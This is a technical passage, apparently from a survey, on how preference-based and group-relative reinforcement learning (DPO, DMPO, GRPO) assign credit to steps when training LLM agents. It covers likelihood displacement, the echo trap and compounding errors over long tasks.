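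The gains over ETO were uneven. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and the noisy attempts removed, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

With the noisy attempts included, DMPO scored 66.6 on WebShop, compared with 64.1 for ordinary DPO, but only 43.3 on seen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.4 for DPO. In the conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, ETO scored 8.29 and DMPO 8.28. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to command-line agents, on the grounds that standard DPO ignores how the environment changes between turns.

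Ma and colleagues also dispute the mathematics. They argue that DMPO applies the discount twice and that its division by length has no rigorous justification. Their own solution is to compare stretches with equal numbers of turns. When they made the lengths unequal on purpose, results got worse:

| Turns from the rejected side | Turns from the preferred side | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
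| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

Both collapses happened when the rejected side was longer, as it usually is when an agent gets stuck. Whole conversations of unequal length did not cause a collapse, perhaps because the relative difference in length was smaller.

### Random environments

Whether unequal length is a problem in theory depends on the environment. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO step by step for text generation, where adding a token to a text always gives the same result. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a situation under the best policy, counting the penalty for leaving the frozen copy. For the best policy, each action's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the reward at that step plus the change in $V^*$. Over a complete trajectory the changes add up to $-V^*(s_1)$, because nothing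 is left to earn at the end:

$$\sum_{j}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}=R-V^*(s_1)$$

Both trajectories start from the same $s_1$, so this term cancels whatever their lengths. The argument applies only to complete trajectories, not to the short stretches in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

It also needs an environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way. If the response is partly random, the best policy can only take account of the average value of what comes next, and the sum gains another term:

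$$\sum_{j}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}=R-V^*(s_1)-\sum_j\Big(V^*(s_{j+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{j+1})\mid s_j,a_j\big]\Big)$$

The terms in the last sum measure luck, meaning how much better or worse each response was than expected. The DPO loss leaves them out, so training attributes luck to the agent's actions.

Suppose the payment system rejects one payment in ten at random. An agent that does everything right will sometimes fail, and its trajectory then becomes the rejected one in a pair, so training pushes down the probability of every correct step. The formula for $\pi^*$ would make these payment failures thousands of times less likely relative to successes, but no choice of actions can do that. Other people also introduce randomness. Ma and colleagues point out that when an agent restarts a conversation, a higher score may simply reflect a change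 in how its partner behaved.

DMPO does not solve this. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in general no loss can exactly optimise the objective in a changing multi-turn environment, and describe theirs as a good approximation. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of luck if good and bad luck are equally likely for both trajectories in a pair. In ETO they are not equally likely, because the expert trajectories are mostly successes selected in advance, while the agent gets one attempt per task.

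### When the preferred trajectory loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both trajectories become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −40, and after training the preferred one is at −45 and the rejected one at −60. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is now $0.1\times(-5+20)=1.5$, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to produce the preferred trajectory.

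Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it occurs even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to unsafe requests in which the preferred response was a refusal. The model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses lose probability on test data as well as on training data.

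The main cause is similarity between the two responses. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, before it predicts each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses, the score that best predicted displacement is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. In that case, lowering the probability of one response also lowers the probability of the other.

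Razin and colleagues studied single responses, but agent trajectories seem at least as vulnerable, because two attempts at the same payment share most of their subject matter and often most of their actions. The formula also sums embeddings without dividing by length, so a rejected trajectory five times as long as a similar preferred one would get a high score. This might partly explain why training collapsed when Ma and colleagues made the rejected side longer.

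A common remedy is to add an imitation loss for the preferred trajectory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)$$

Preferred actions now get a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\lambda$, which stays positive even when the margin is large, while the weight on rejected actions is unchanged. Xiong and colleagues add the $\lambda$ term because an agent usually has far fewer correct actions than incorrect ones, so probability taken from one wrong action can easily go to another.

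Chen and Yuille measured the imitation term's effect on a tool-use benchmark, using pairs of single actions. Without it, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 76.5% to 62.5% for a Gemma model. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.008, so at the start of training the imitation term was more than a hundred times as strong as the preference term. The comparison with wrong actions still mattered, since imitation alone on the same augmented data reached 83.4% with the Qwen model.

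In Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusals, removing pairs with a high CHES score worked better than using an imitation loss. Neither remedy identifies the faulty step. The imitation loss reinforces everything the expert did, including any detours, and training still penalizes the correct steps in the failed attempt as much as it penalizes the error.

### Errors that recur across many pairs

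A single pair provides little information about individual steps, but an agent trains on hundreds or thousands of pairs. Correct steps appear in both preferred and rejected trajectories, while errors appear mostly in rejected ones. Over many pairs, the updates that make correct steps more or less likely could roughly cancel, so that the main remaining effect is to make errors less likely. This is the best argument for training on whole trajectories, and the invoice example shows that it can work.

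Suppose each of the 48 failures is paired with an expert trajectory that selects the right account. Suppose also that the model generalises well enough that changing the probability of one wording of a step affects all wordings of it, and that the agent's reasoning contains a harmless phrase, such as "Let me", that the expert never uses.

| Feature | Times preferred | Times rejected | Net push at weight 0.05 |
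|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Selects the right account | 48 | 30 | +0.9 |
| Selects the wrong account | 0 | 18 | −0.9 |
| Uses the harmless phrase | 0 | 48 | −2.4 |

Training has the desired effect in the first three rows. Opening the invoice gets no net push, and the two account choices move in the right directions, even though the agent chose correctly in most of the failures. The weakness is in the last row, where training pushes against the phrase more than twice as hard as against the error because the phrase distinguishes the agent from the expert every time.

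Pairing the agent's own successes with its own failures removes this problem, because the phrase is equally common in both. In the invoice example, the agent selects the right account in 70 of 72 successes (97%) and 30 of 48 failures (63%). With random pairing, the average push per pair is $0.05\times(0.972-0.625)\approx+0.017$ for the right account and about $-0.017$ for the wrong one. This is slightly weaker than the push of about 0.019 with expert trajectories.

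There is some evidence that the source of the preferred text matters. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo produce the better conversations instead of the agent itself. The conversations were better, but the agent trained on them scored 8.11 instead of 8.42. A possible reason, they suggest, is that the preferred text was much less probable under the agent's own policy than the rejected text.

Theory partly supports the argument. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO can represent any division of the reward among tokens, and they report that DPO performs "some type of credit assignment". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cites this work against the view that DPO can only score a response as a whole. A trained model can therefore assign different values to different steps, even with equal weights in each update.

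But a model that can represent the right division won't necessarily learn it. Each pair constrains only the difference between two sums, so a single pair fits equally well whether the fault lies in step 1 or step 3. Further pairs narrow this down if they contain different combinations of steps. If the agent skips the summary page every time it selects the wrong account, no number of pairs will show which of the two caused the failure. Rare errors are also hard to learn about, because chance differences between the two sides can easily hide a mistake that occurs in only two or three pairs.

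More data cannot help if the trajectories omit something that influenced the choice. Zhang proves that text, actions and outcomes alone may not even reveal whether an action helps or harms. For example, a clerk demonstrating payments might learn by phone which of two nearly identical accounts is in use. The clerk chooses each account half the time and always succeeds, and the recorded history looks the same in both cases. The records fit a world where the first account always works and the second works only on some days, but they fit the reverse equally well.

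This particular problem does not arise with an agent's own attempts if the record contains everything the model read. The agent's choice between the accounts then cannot depend on hidden information, so comparing success rates after each choice is fair. The comparison requires repeated attempts at the same task, but ETO makes only one per round.

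## Scoring a group of trajectories against its average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt against the average of its group, so it doesn't need an expert. All steps in an attempt share that score, so a single failed payment is no more useful for finding the faulty step than it is in ETO. Over many attempts, the scores average out to the right values, but they are noisy, so small effects take a great many attempts to show.

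### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO for mathematics problems. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward at every token. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO replaces the value model's predictions with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem.

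For an agent, one update has five parts:

1. The current policy attempts a task $G$ times from the same starting state. Groups of eight are common for agents, while DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question.
2. The environment gives each attempt an outcome reward, $R_1$ to $R_G$.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

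4. Every token that the agent generated in attempt $i$ gets the score $\hat A_i$.
5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive score and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the score.

Two limits keep the policy from changing too fast. The first is clipping, which comes from PPO. With a setting of 0.2, a token with a positive score stops contributing to the update once the new policy makes it more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the agent generated it. The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, as in the objective behind DPO.

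Suppose the agent tries to pay the same invoice eight times and succeeds five times. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so every token in a success scores +0.77 and every token in a failure scores −1.29. If one attempt failed because the agent chose the wrong account, the tokens it used to open the invoice also score −1.29. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same rule rewards harmful turns whenever the attempt succeeds.

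Papers usually call $\hat A_i$ an advantage. For a single step, it is only a very rough estimate of the advantage defined earlier.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, a success scores $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure scores $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among eight attempts scores 2.65, while each success scores 1 when half the group succeeds. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* warns that the division can produce disproportionately large updates for very easy and very hard tasks, and considers a version without it. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the division for ALFWorld but drops it for WebShop.

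### Differences from ranked pairs

Because GRPO collects new attempts for every update, the agent trains on the mistakes it makes now, including new ones that earlier updates caused.

GRPO also compares the agent's attempts only with each other, so the updates to harmless habits, such as the phrase "Let me", roughly cancel out. The drawback is that the agent has to succeed sometimes, because every step gets a score of zero if every attempt in the group fails. An expert trajectory, by contrast, shows how to do a task the agent has never solved.

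A third difference is that GRPO takes the size of reward differences into account, whereas DPO treats a purchase worth 0.75 against one worth 0.5 exactly like 1.0 against 0. In a GRPO group with rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the scores are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the best purchase is reinforced three times as strongly as the second best. But dividing by the standard deviation preserves these proportions only within a group. If half the attempts earn 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the scores are −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1.

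The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more attempts per prompt than other online methods, because each attempt's score depends entirely on the other attempts in its group.

### Why the average is right

In the earlier example, 72 of the 120 invoice attempts succeed, so the mean reward is 0.6. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, each step in a successful attempt scores +0.4 and each step in a failed one scores −0.6.

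| Action | Successes | Failures | Average score | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the invoice | 72 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the name and amount | 72 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Selects the right account | 70 | 30 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3. Selects the wrong account | 2 | 18 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For the right account, for example, the average is $(70\times0.4-30\times0.6)/100=+0.1$. Each attempt scores either +0.4 or −0.6, so only the average reflects what the choice was worth.

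At later steps the averages need a correction. If $s_1$ is the starting situation, the average score of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R-V(s_1)\mid s,a]=A(s,a)+\big(V(s)-V(s_1)\big)$$

The term in brackets measures how well the attempt was already going before the action. Suppose that after choosing the wrong account, the agent notices the mistake on the summary page one time in eight and then succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise it fails, which gives the value of 0.1 from the original example.

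| On the summary page | Average score | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 |
| Overlooks the mistake | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

Both average scores are 0.5 too low because the attempt was already in trouble. This doesn't bias training, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

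Adding the same amount to the score of every action in a situation therefore doesn't change the average update. That update depends on the difference between the scores for noticing and overlooking, which is 0.8 in both columns. Random events in the environment are harmless on average for a similar reason. If the payment system rejects one payment in ten at random, the rejections affect attempts with good and bad choices alike.

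The full method differs from this ideal in a few ways. The group's mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks all scores by an eighth in groups of eight but does not change their sign. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts, and in a small group the standard deviation depends on chance. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so if steps are equally long, each step of a 50-step failure gets a fifth of the penalty that each step of a 10-step failure gets. The main problem with sharing one score among all steps is still noise.

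### How many attempts a small effect needs

With a success rate of 0.6, the outcome of an attempt has a variance of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and a standard deviation of 0.49, which is about five times the advantage of choosing the right account.

To see what this means for learning, suppose $n$ attempts take one action and $n$ take another, and the outcomes after each have a variance of 0.24. The difference between the two average outcomes has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.24/n}$. A true difference of $d$ equals two standard errors when

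$$n=\frac{8\times0.24}{d^2}=\frac{1.92}{d^2}$$

| Difference in success rate | Attempts needed with each action |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 192 |
| 0.05 | 768 |

The difference between the two accounts in the first row, 0.7 against 0.1, shows up within a handful of attempts. Detecting the effect of an action that changes the success rate by five percentage points takes about 770 attempts of each kind, because halving the effect quadruples the number of attempts needed.

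The agent also picks the wrong account in only one attempt out of six, so collecting six examples takes about 36 attempts. A group of eight attempts contains no example 23% of the time, and scoring that group provides no information about the choice.

In practice, each update combines many groups. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses 16 groups of eight, or 128 attempts. If all of them were invoice payments with a similar pair of accounts, about 21 would contain the wrong choice, and one update would be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two equally common actions would take 12 such updates. A run of 250 updates could do this, provided the same decision comes up in most tasks and the model treats it as the same decision each time.

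Decisions specific to one task are much harder to learn. Song and colleagues used 3,321 ALFWorld training tasks, so 32,000 attempts would give each task about ten. With so few, the agent can learn about a decision's small effect only if similar decisions come up in other tasks.

Training can make use of an effect smaller than two standard errors, because each update moves slightly in the right direction on average and many random errors cancel over time. The noise also affects steps that make no difference to the outcome. If all eight attempts open the invoice with the same words, their scores add up to zero and the step stays as it is, at least when the loss does not divide by length. But if the wording varies, training favours whichever phrases happened to appear in the successful attempts.

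### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

GRPO's results on ALFWorld look very different from the 22.1 that PPO scored on seen tasks in the 2024 ETO experiments. The most widely quoted figures come from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, which uses GRPO as a baseline. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the experiment with the smaller of its two models and got similar results. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) trained two model sizes on ALFWorld only, and *SAPO* includes a newer and larger model. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations where available.

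| GRPO results in | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
| *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.8 ± 1.0 | 56.8 ± 2.3 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | – |
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
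| Li | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | – |
| *SAPO* | Qwen3-14B | 83.8 ± 8.6 | 77.2 ± 6.6 |

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) cautions that published results on these benchmarks differ in training budget, evaluation protocol and test split. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the gap to 22.1 is far too large to come from these factors alone.

PPO's results have also improved, so the switch from PPO to GRPO does not explain the improvement. *AttnSR* (2026) tested both methods on 274 ALFWorld tasks, the same number as in the ETO tests. PPO solved 92.9% of the seen tasks and 89.6% of the unseen ones, compared with 75.0% and 64.2% for GRPO. The difference may not come from the algorithm alone, because both methods made four attempts per training task, but GRPO made all four in one pass while PPO spread them over four passes. On WebShop, the results were closer, with fully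 correct purchases in 40.2% of tasks for PPO and 37.8% for GRPO.

The pass-or-fail reward also cannot be the whole explanation for PPO's failure in 2024, although Song and colleagues partly blamed it, because ALFWorld still gives the same kind of reward. A better starting agent is not a sufficient explanation either, because Li's larger model solved only 12.5% of tasks before training, far fewer than the imitation-trained agent used to start the 2024 run.

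The base model and much of the setup around it did change. The 2024 agent used Llama-2-7B-Chat and read its entire history before each action. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization*, the ALFWorld prompt contains only the most recent steps and lists every action the environment currently allows. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* limits the history to the two latest steps and allows up to 50 turns per task. Shorter prompts reduce the compute needed to train on long attempts, and the list of allowed actions makes random exploration more productive. No experiment has tested these changes one at a time against the 2024 setup, so their separate effects are unknown.

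Longer training also seems to help. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, a control that gives each trajectory a single outcome score reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B after up to 300 updates, 13 points above the usual GRPO figure for this model. The paper reports the best of many checkpoints, which inflates the result somewhat. The control also applies a small penalty of 0.1 to the step where an invalid action occurs, so the training signal isn't based purely on outcomes.

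GRPO does not always work this well. In *RLCSD* (2026), it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on ALFWorld only from about 43% to about 47%, with a limit of 30 steps per attempt. Averages can also hide large differences between types of task. In the Group-in-Group experiments with the smallest model, GRPO solved 85.3% of tasks that involve moving one object but only 53.5% of those with two. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) found that giving credit to single steps helped most on the types where GRPO was weakest, with gains of about fifty points. The paper attributes this to outcome-only methods rarely getting a reward on tasks they rarely solve.

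### The echo trap

Training from outcome rewards can also collapse. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three small games. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between a safe option and a risky one. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target, and in Frozen Lake it crosses a grid where it often slips sideways. Each update used 16 attempts at each of eight starting positions.

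With both PPO and GRPO, performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the model wrote varied reasoning about what the names of the two options suggested, but later it repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap". A 3-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop did not collapse, which they attribute to its good command of language and high rewards from the start.

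In Frozen Lake with PPO, the first sign of collapse was a sharp drop in the spread of rewards within groups at update 40, well before the average reward fell at update 90. Spikes in the size of the gradient came later, and recovery was unlikely after them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the echo trap occurs because training over-amplifies shortcuts already in the model's reasoning, much as models deteriorate when trained on their own output. They don't attribute it to credit assignment. Training also collapsed on Bandit, which supports their view because the task lasts only one turn, so the agent cannot confuse the effect of one step with that of another.

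The paper does suggest that the sparse, delayed reward may cause a separate problem, the gradual loss of reasoning in tasks with several turns. In Sokoban, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates, and some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning. An outcome reward cannot distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. But the shrinkage alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since reasoning in the single-turn Bandit game shrank by about the same proportion, from 66 tokens to 18. Removing the reasoning provides better evidence, because it lowered scores on Bandit but raised them from 18.8% to 26.2% on a version of Sokoban with new symbols.

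PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, probably because its value model smooths the reward signal. But GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where only a third of moves go in the intended direction and values are hard to predict.

The most effective remedy was to train only on the starting positions where outcomes varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% extended stable training from 100 updates to 140, and keeping only the most variable half prevented the collapse.

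In *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise explanation for a related failure, in which reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the task. They sorted tasks by how much rewards varied within each group and measured what drove the updates. Where rewards varied little, the task reward contributed almost nothing, while the terms that keep the policy close to its reference model and keep its output varied stayed just as strong. These terms ignore what the task requires, so they gradually erase the differences in reasoning between tasks. The remedy is again to keep the groups with the most varied rewards. This removes noisy groups from the update, but all steps of a trajectory in the remaining groups still share one score.

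## How the difficulty grows with the length of the task

Even in a six-step task such as paying an invoice, the outcome of one attempt is weak evidence about any single step. In a task of several hundred steps, a small error rate at each step makes failure frequent, so a whole group of attempts may contain no success to learn from. Most steps also have less influence on the result than in a short task.

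### Errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$:

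$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

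Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But a mistake can also make further mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate at the start.

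To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the history was part of the problem. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but they also made more mistakes after a history full of errors.

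Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model starts afresh each turn. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

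Another test measured how many words models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 additions and Gemini about one in 540.

Adding numbers is much simpler than acting in an environment that can change or respond unexpectedly, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in ALFWorld and WebShop. Because of self-conditioning, a failed trajectory can contain a long series of errors that all follow from one early mistake, and training on the outcome penalizes them all equally.

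### Lengthening tasks on purpose

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied the effect of length in more realistic agent tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's retries do not add to it. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks before changing a file, or by joining separate tasks into one.

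The benchmark has over 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet each ran three times on each set of tasks, producing more than 3,100 trajectories between them. As the tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply to almost zero. The drop came after only a small increase in length for web agents, and after larger increases for agents working with operating systems and databases.

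If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the success rate would follow $p^T$, which falls fastest at the start and then flattens out. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop suggests instead that the error rate rises with length, as it did in the adding task. The shape of the curves is only rough evidence, though, because each level of lengthening can add a different number of actions.

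A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Planning errors, misunderstood instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated earlier mistakes made up 72.5%. The rest came from false assumptions and from information the agent had lost or ignored. In one of the database examples, the agent builds an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records. All its later queries use that table, so each can be correct in itself and still give an inflated number. An outcome-based update would penalise all of those queries.

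Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. But they tested models from 2025, and newer ones complete far longer tasks.

### Groups without a success

As tasks get longer, every attempt fails in more of GRPO's groups, and those groups provide no training signal. The table shows how often all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome if the agent is 99% reliable at each step and cannot recover from a mistake.

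| Steps | Success rate | All eight succeed | All eight fail | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 45% | about 0% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.03% | 3% | 97% |
| 200 | 13% | about 0% | 32% | 68% |
| 460 | 1% | about 0% | 92% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 0% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

A 100-step task produces more useful groups of trajectories than a 10-step one because the shorter task is too easy for the agent. Beyond a few hundred steps, however, nearly all the computation goes into groups that provide no training signal.

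Larger groups help, but they require more computation. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of containing a success. Groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would still contain no successes 53% of the time. Each attempt at a longer task also takes more steps. The agent takes about 46,000 steps per success in the 460-step task, compared with 11 in the 10-step task.

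If one of eight attempts succeeds, training strongly reinforces all of its 460 steps, including any that contributed nothing. ETO doesn't need the agent to succeed, but someone has to provide an expert trajectory of several hundred steps.

Partial credit, as on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, often solves this with fewer resources. Developers can also start with shorter tasks and lengthen them as the agent improves, which keeps success rates in the middle of the table.

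### A smaller share for each step

Even when outcomes differ, a long task leaves less influence for the average step. At the start of an attempt, the expected outcome is the value $V(s_1)$. Each action then moves this expectation up or down by its advantage, random events in the environment move it further, and at the end it equals the actual reward. Each movement averages zero given everything that came before, so the variances of the movements add up to the variance of the outcome:

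$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[A(s_j,a_j)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(R)\;\le\;\tfrac14$$

The limit of 1/4 holds for any reward between 0 and 1, however long the task is, so in a longer task the same total is divided among more steps. If each of the $T$ steps has an equal share, the typical advantage is at most $0.5/\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely actions at each step, one better than the other, and succeeds half the time overall. The last column of the table below uses the two-standard-error threshold from the GRPO calculation.

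| Steps | Largest typical advantage | Difference between the two actions | Attempts needed with each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 200 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 800 |

The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of steps, much more slowly than the number of attempts per success in the previous table.

Steps rarely influence the outcome equally. In the invoice example, the choice of account accounts for 0.05 of the outcome's variance of 0.24, or about a fifth. A single step in a 400-step task can account for as large a share, and it is then just as easy to detect. The limit only rules out long tasks in which many steps each have a large effect.

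A fatal error can still be hard to learn about if it is rare. An agent that succeeds in half of its 100-step attempts and never recovers from a mistake gets each step wrong only 0.7% of the time. Eight examples of a mistake at one particular step would be enough to notice its effect, but the agent needs about 1,200 attempts to produce them.

### Learning a good policy from total rewards

Theorists have worked out how much more data an agent needs if it sees only the result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two kinds of fixed datasets. In one, every step comes with its own reward. In the other, each trajectory comes only with the sum of those rewards. Their method finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing rewards and passes the data to an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward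 at every step. The additional error is at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. To keep the error constant, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so a task twice as long may need eight times as much data. This growth is polynomial, which is far slower than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that if training with step rewards works better in practice, the likely reason is weak algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

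The result depends on $C$, which measures how well the data cover the policy being evaluated. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy reaches them to how often the data do. Suppose the data choose randomly between two actions at every step, and the best policy always takes the first. If the agent's actions don't affect which situations it faces later, $C$ is 2. The ratio for whole trajectories is $2^H$, which exceeds 1,000 after ten steps. Earlier analyses of DPO relied on the ratio for whole trajectories, but Jia and colleagues prove that the ratio for single steps is enough.

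LLM agents may not benefit from this improvement. An agent's situation is its history. If every history counts as a different situation, the ratio at the last step is the same as the ratio for the whole trajectory. The guarantee becomes useful only if many histories can be treated as equivalent, for example all those that end with the right account selected and nothing else changed.

In a pass-or-fail task, the true reward is zero at every step except the last, so a dataset with step rewards contains no more information than one with outcomes. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't compare outcomes with the more informative labels people usually have in mind, which mark a particular step as right or wrong.

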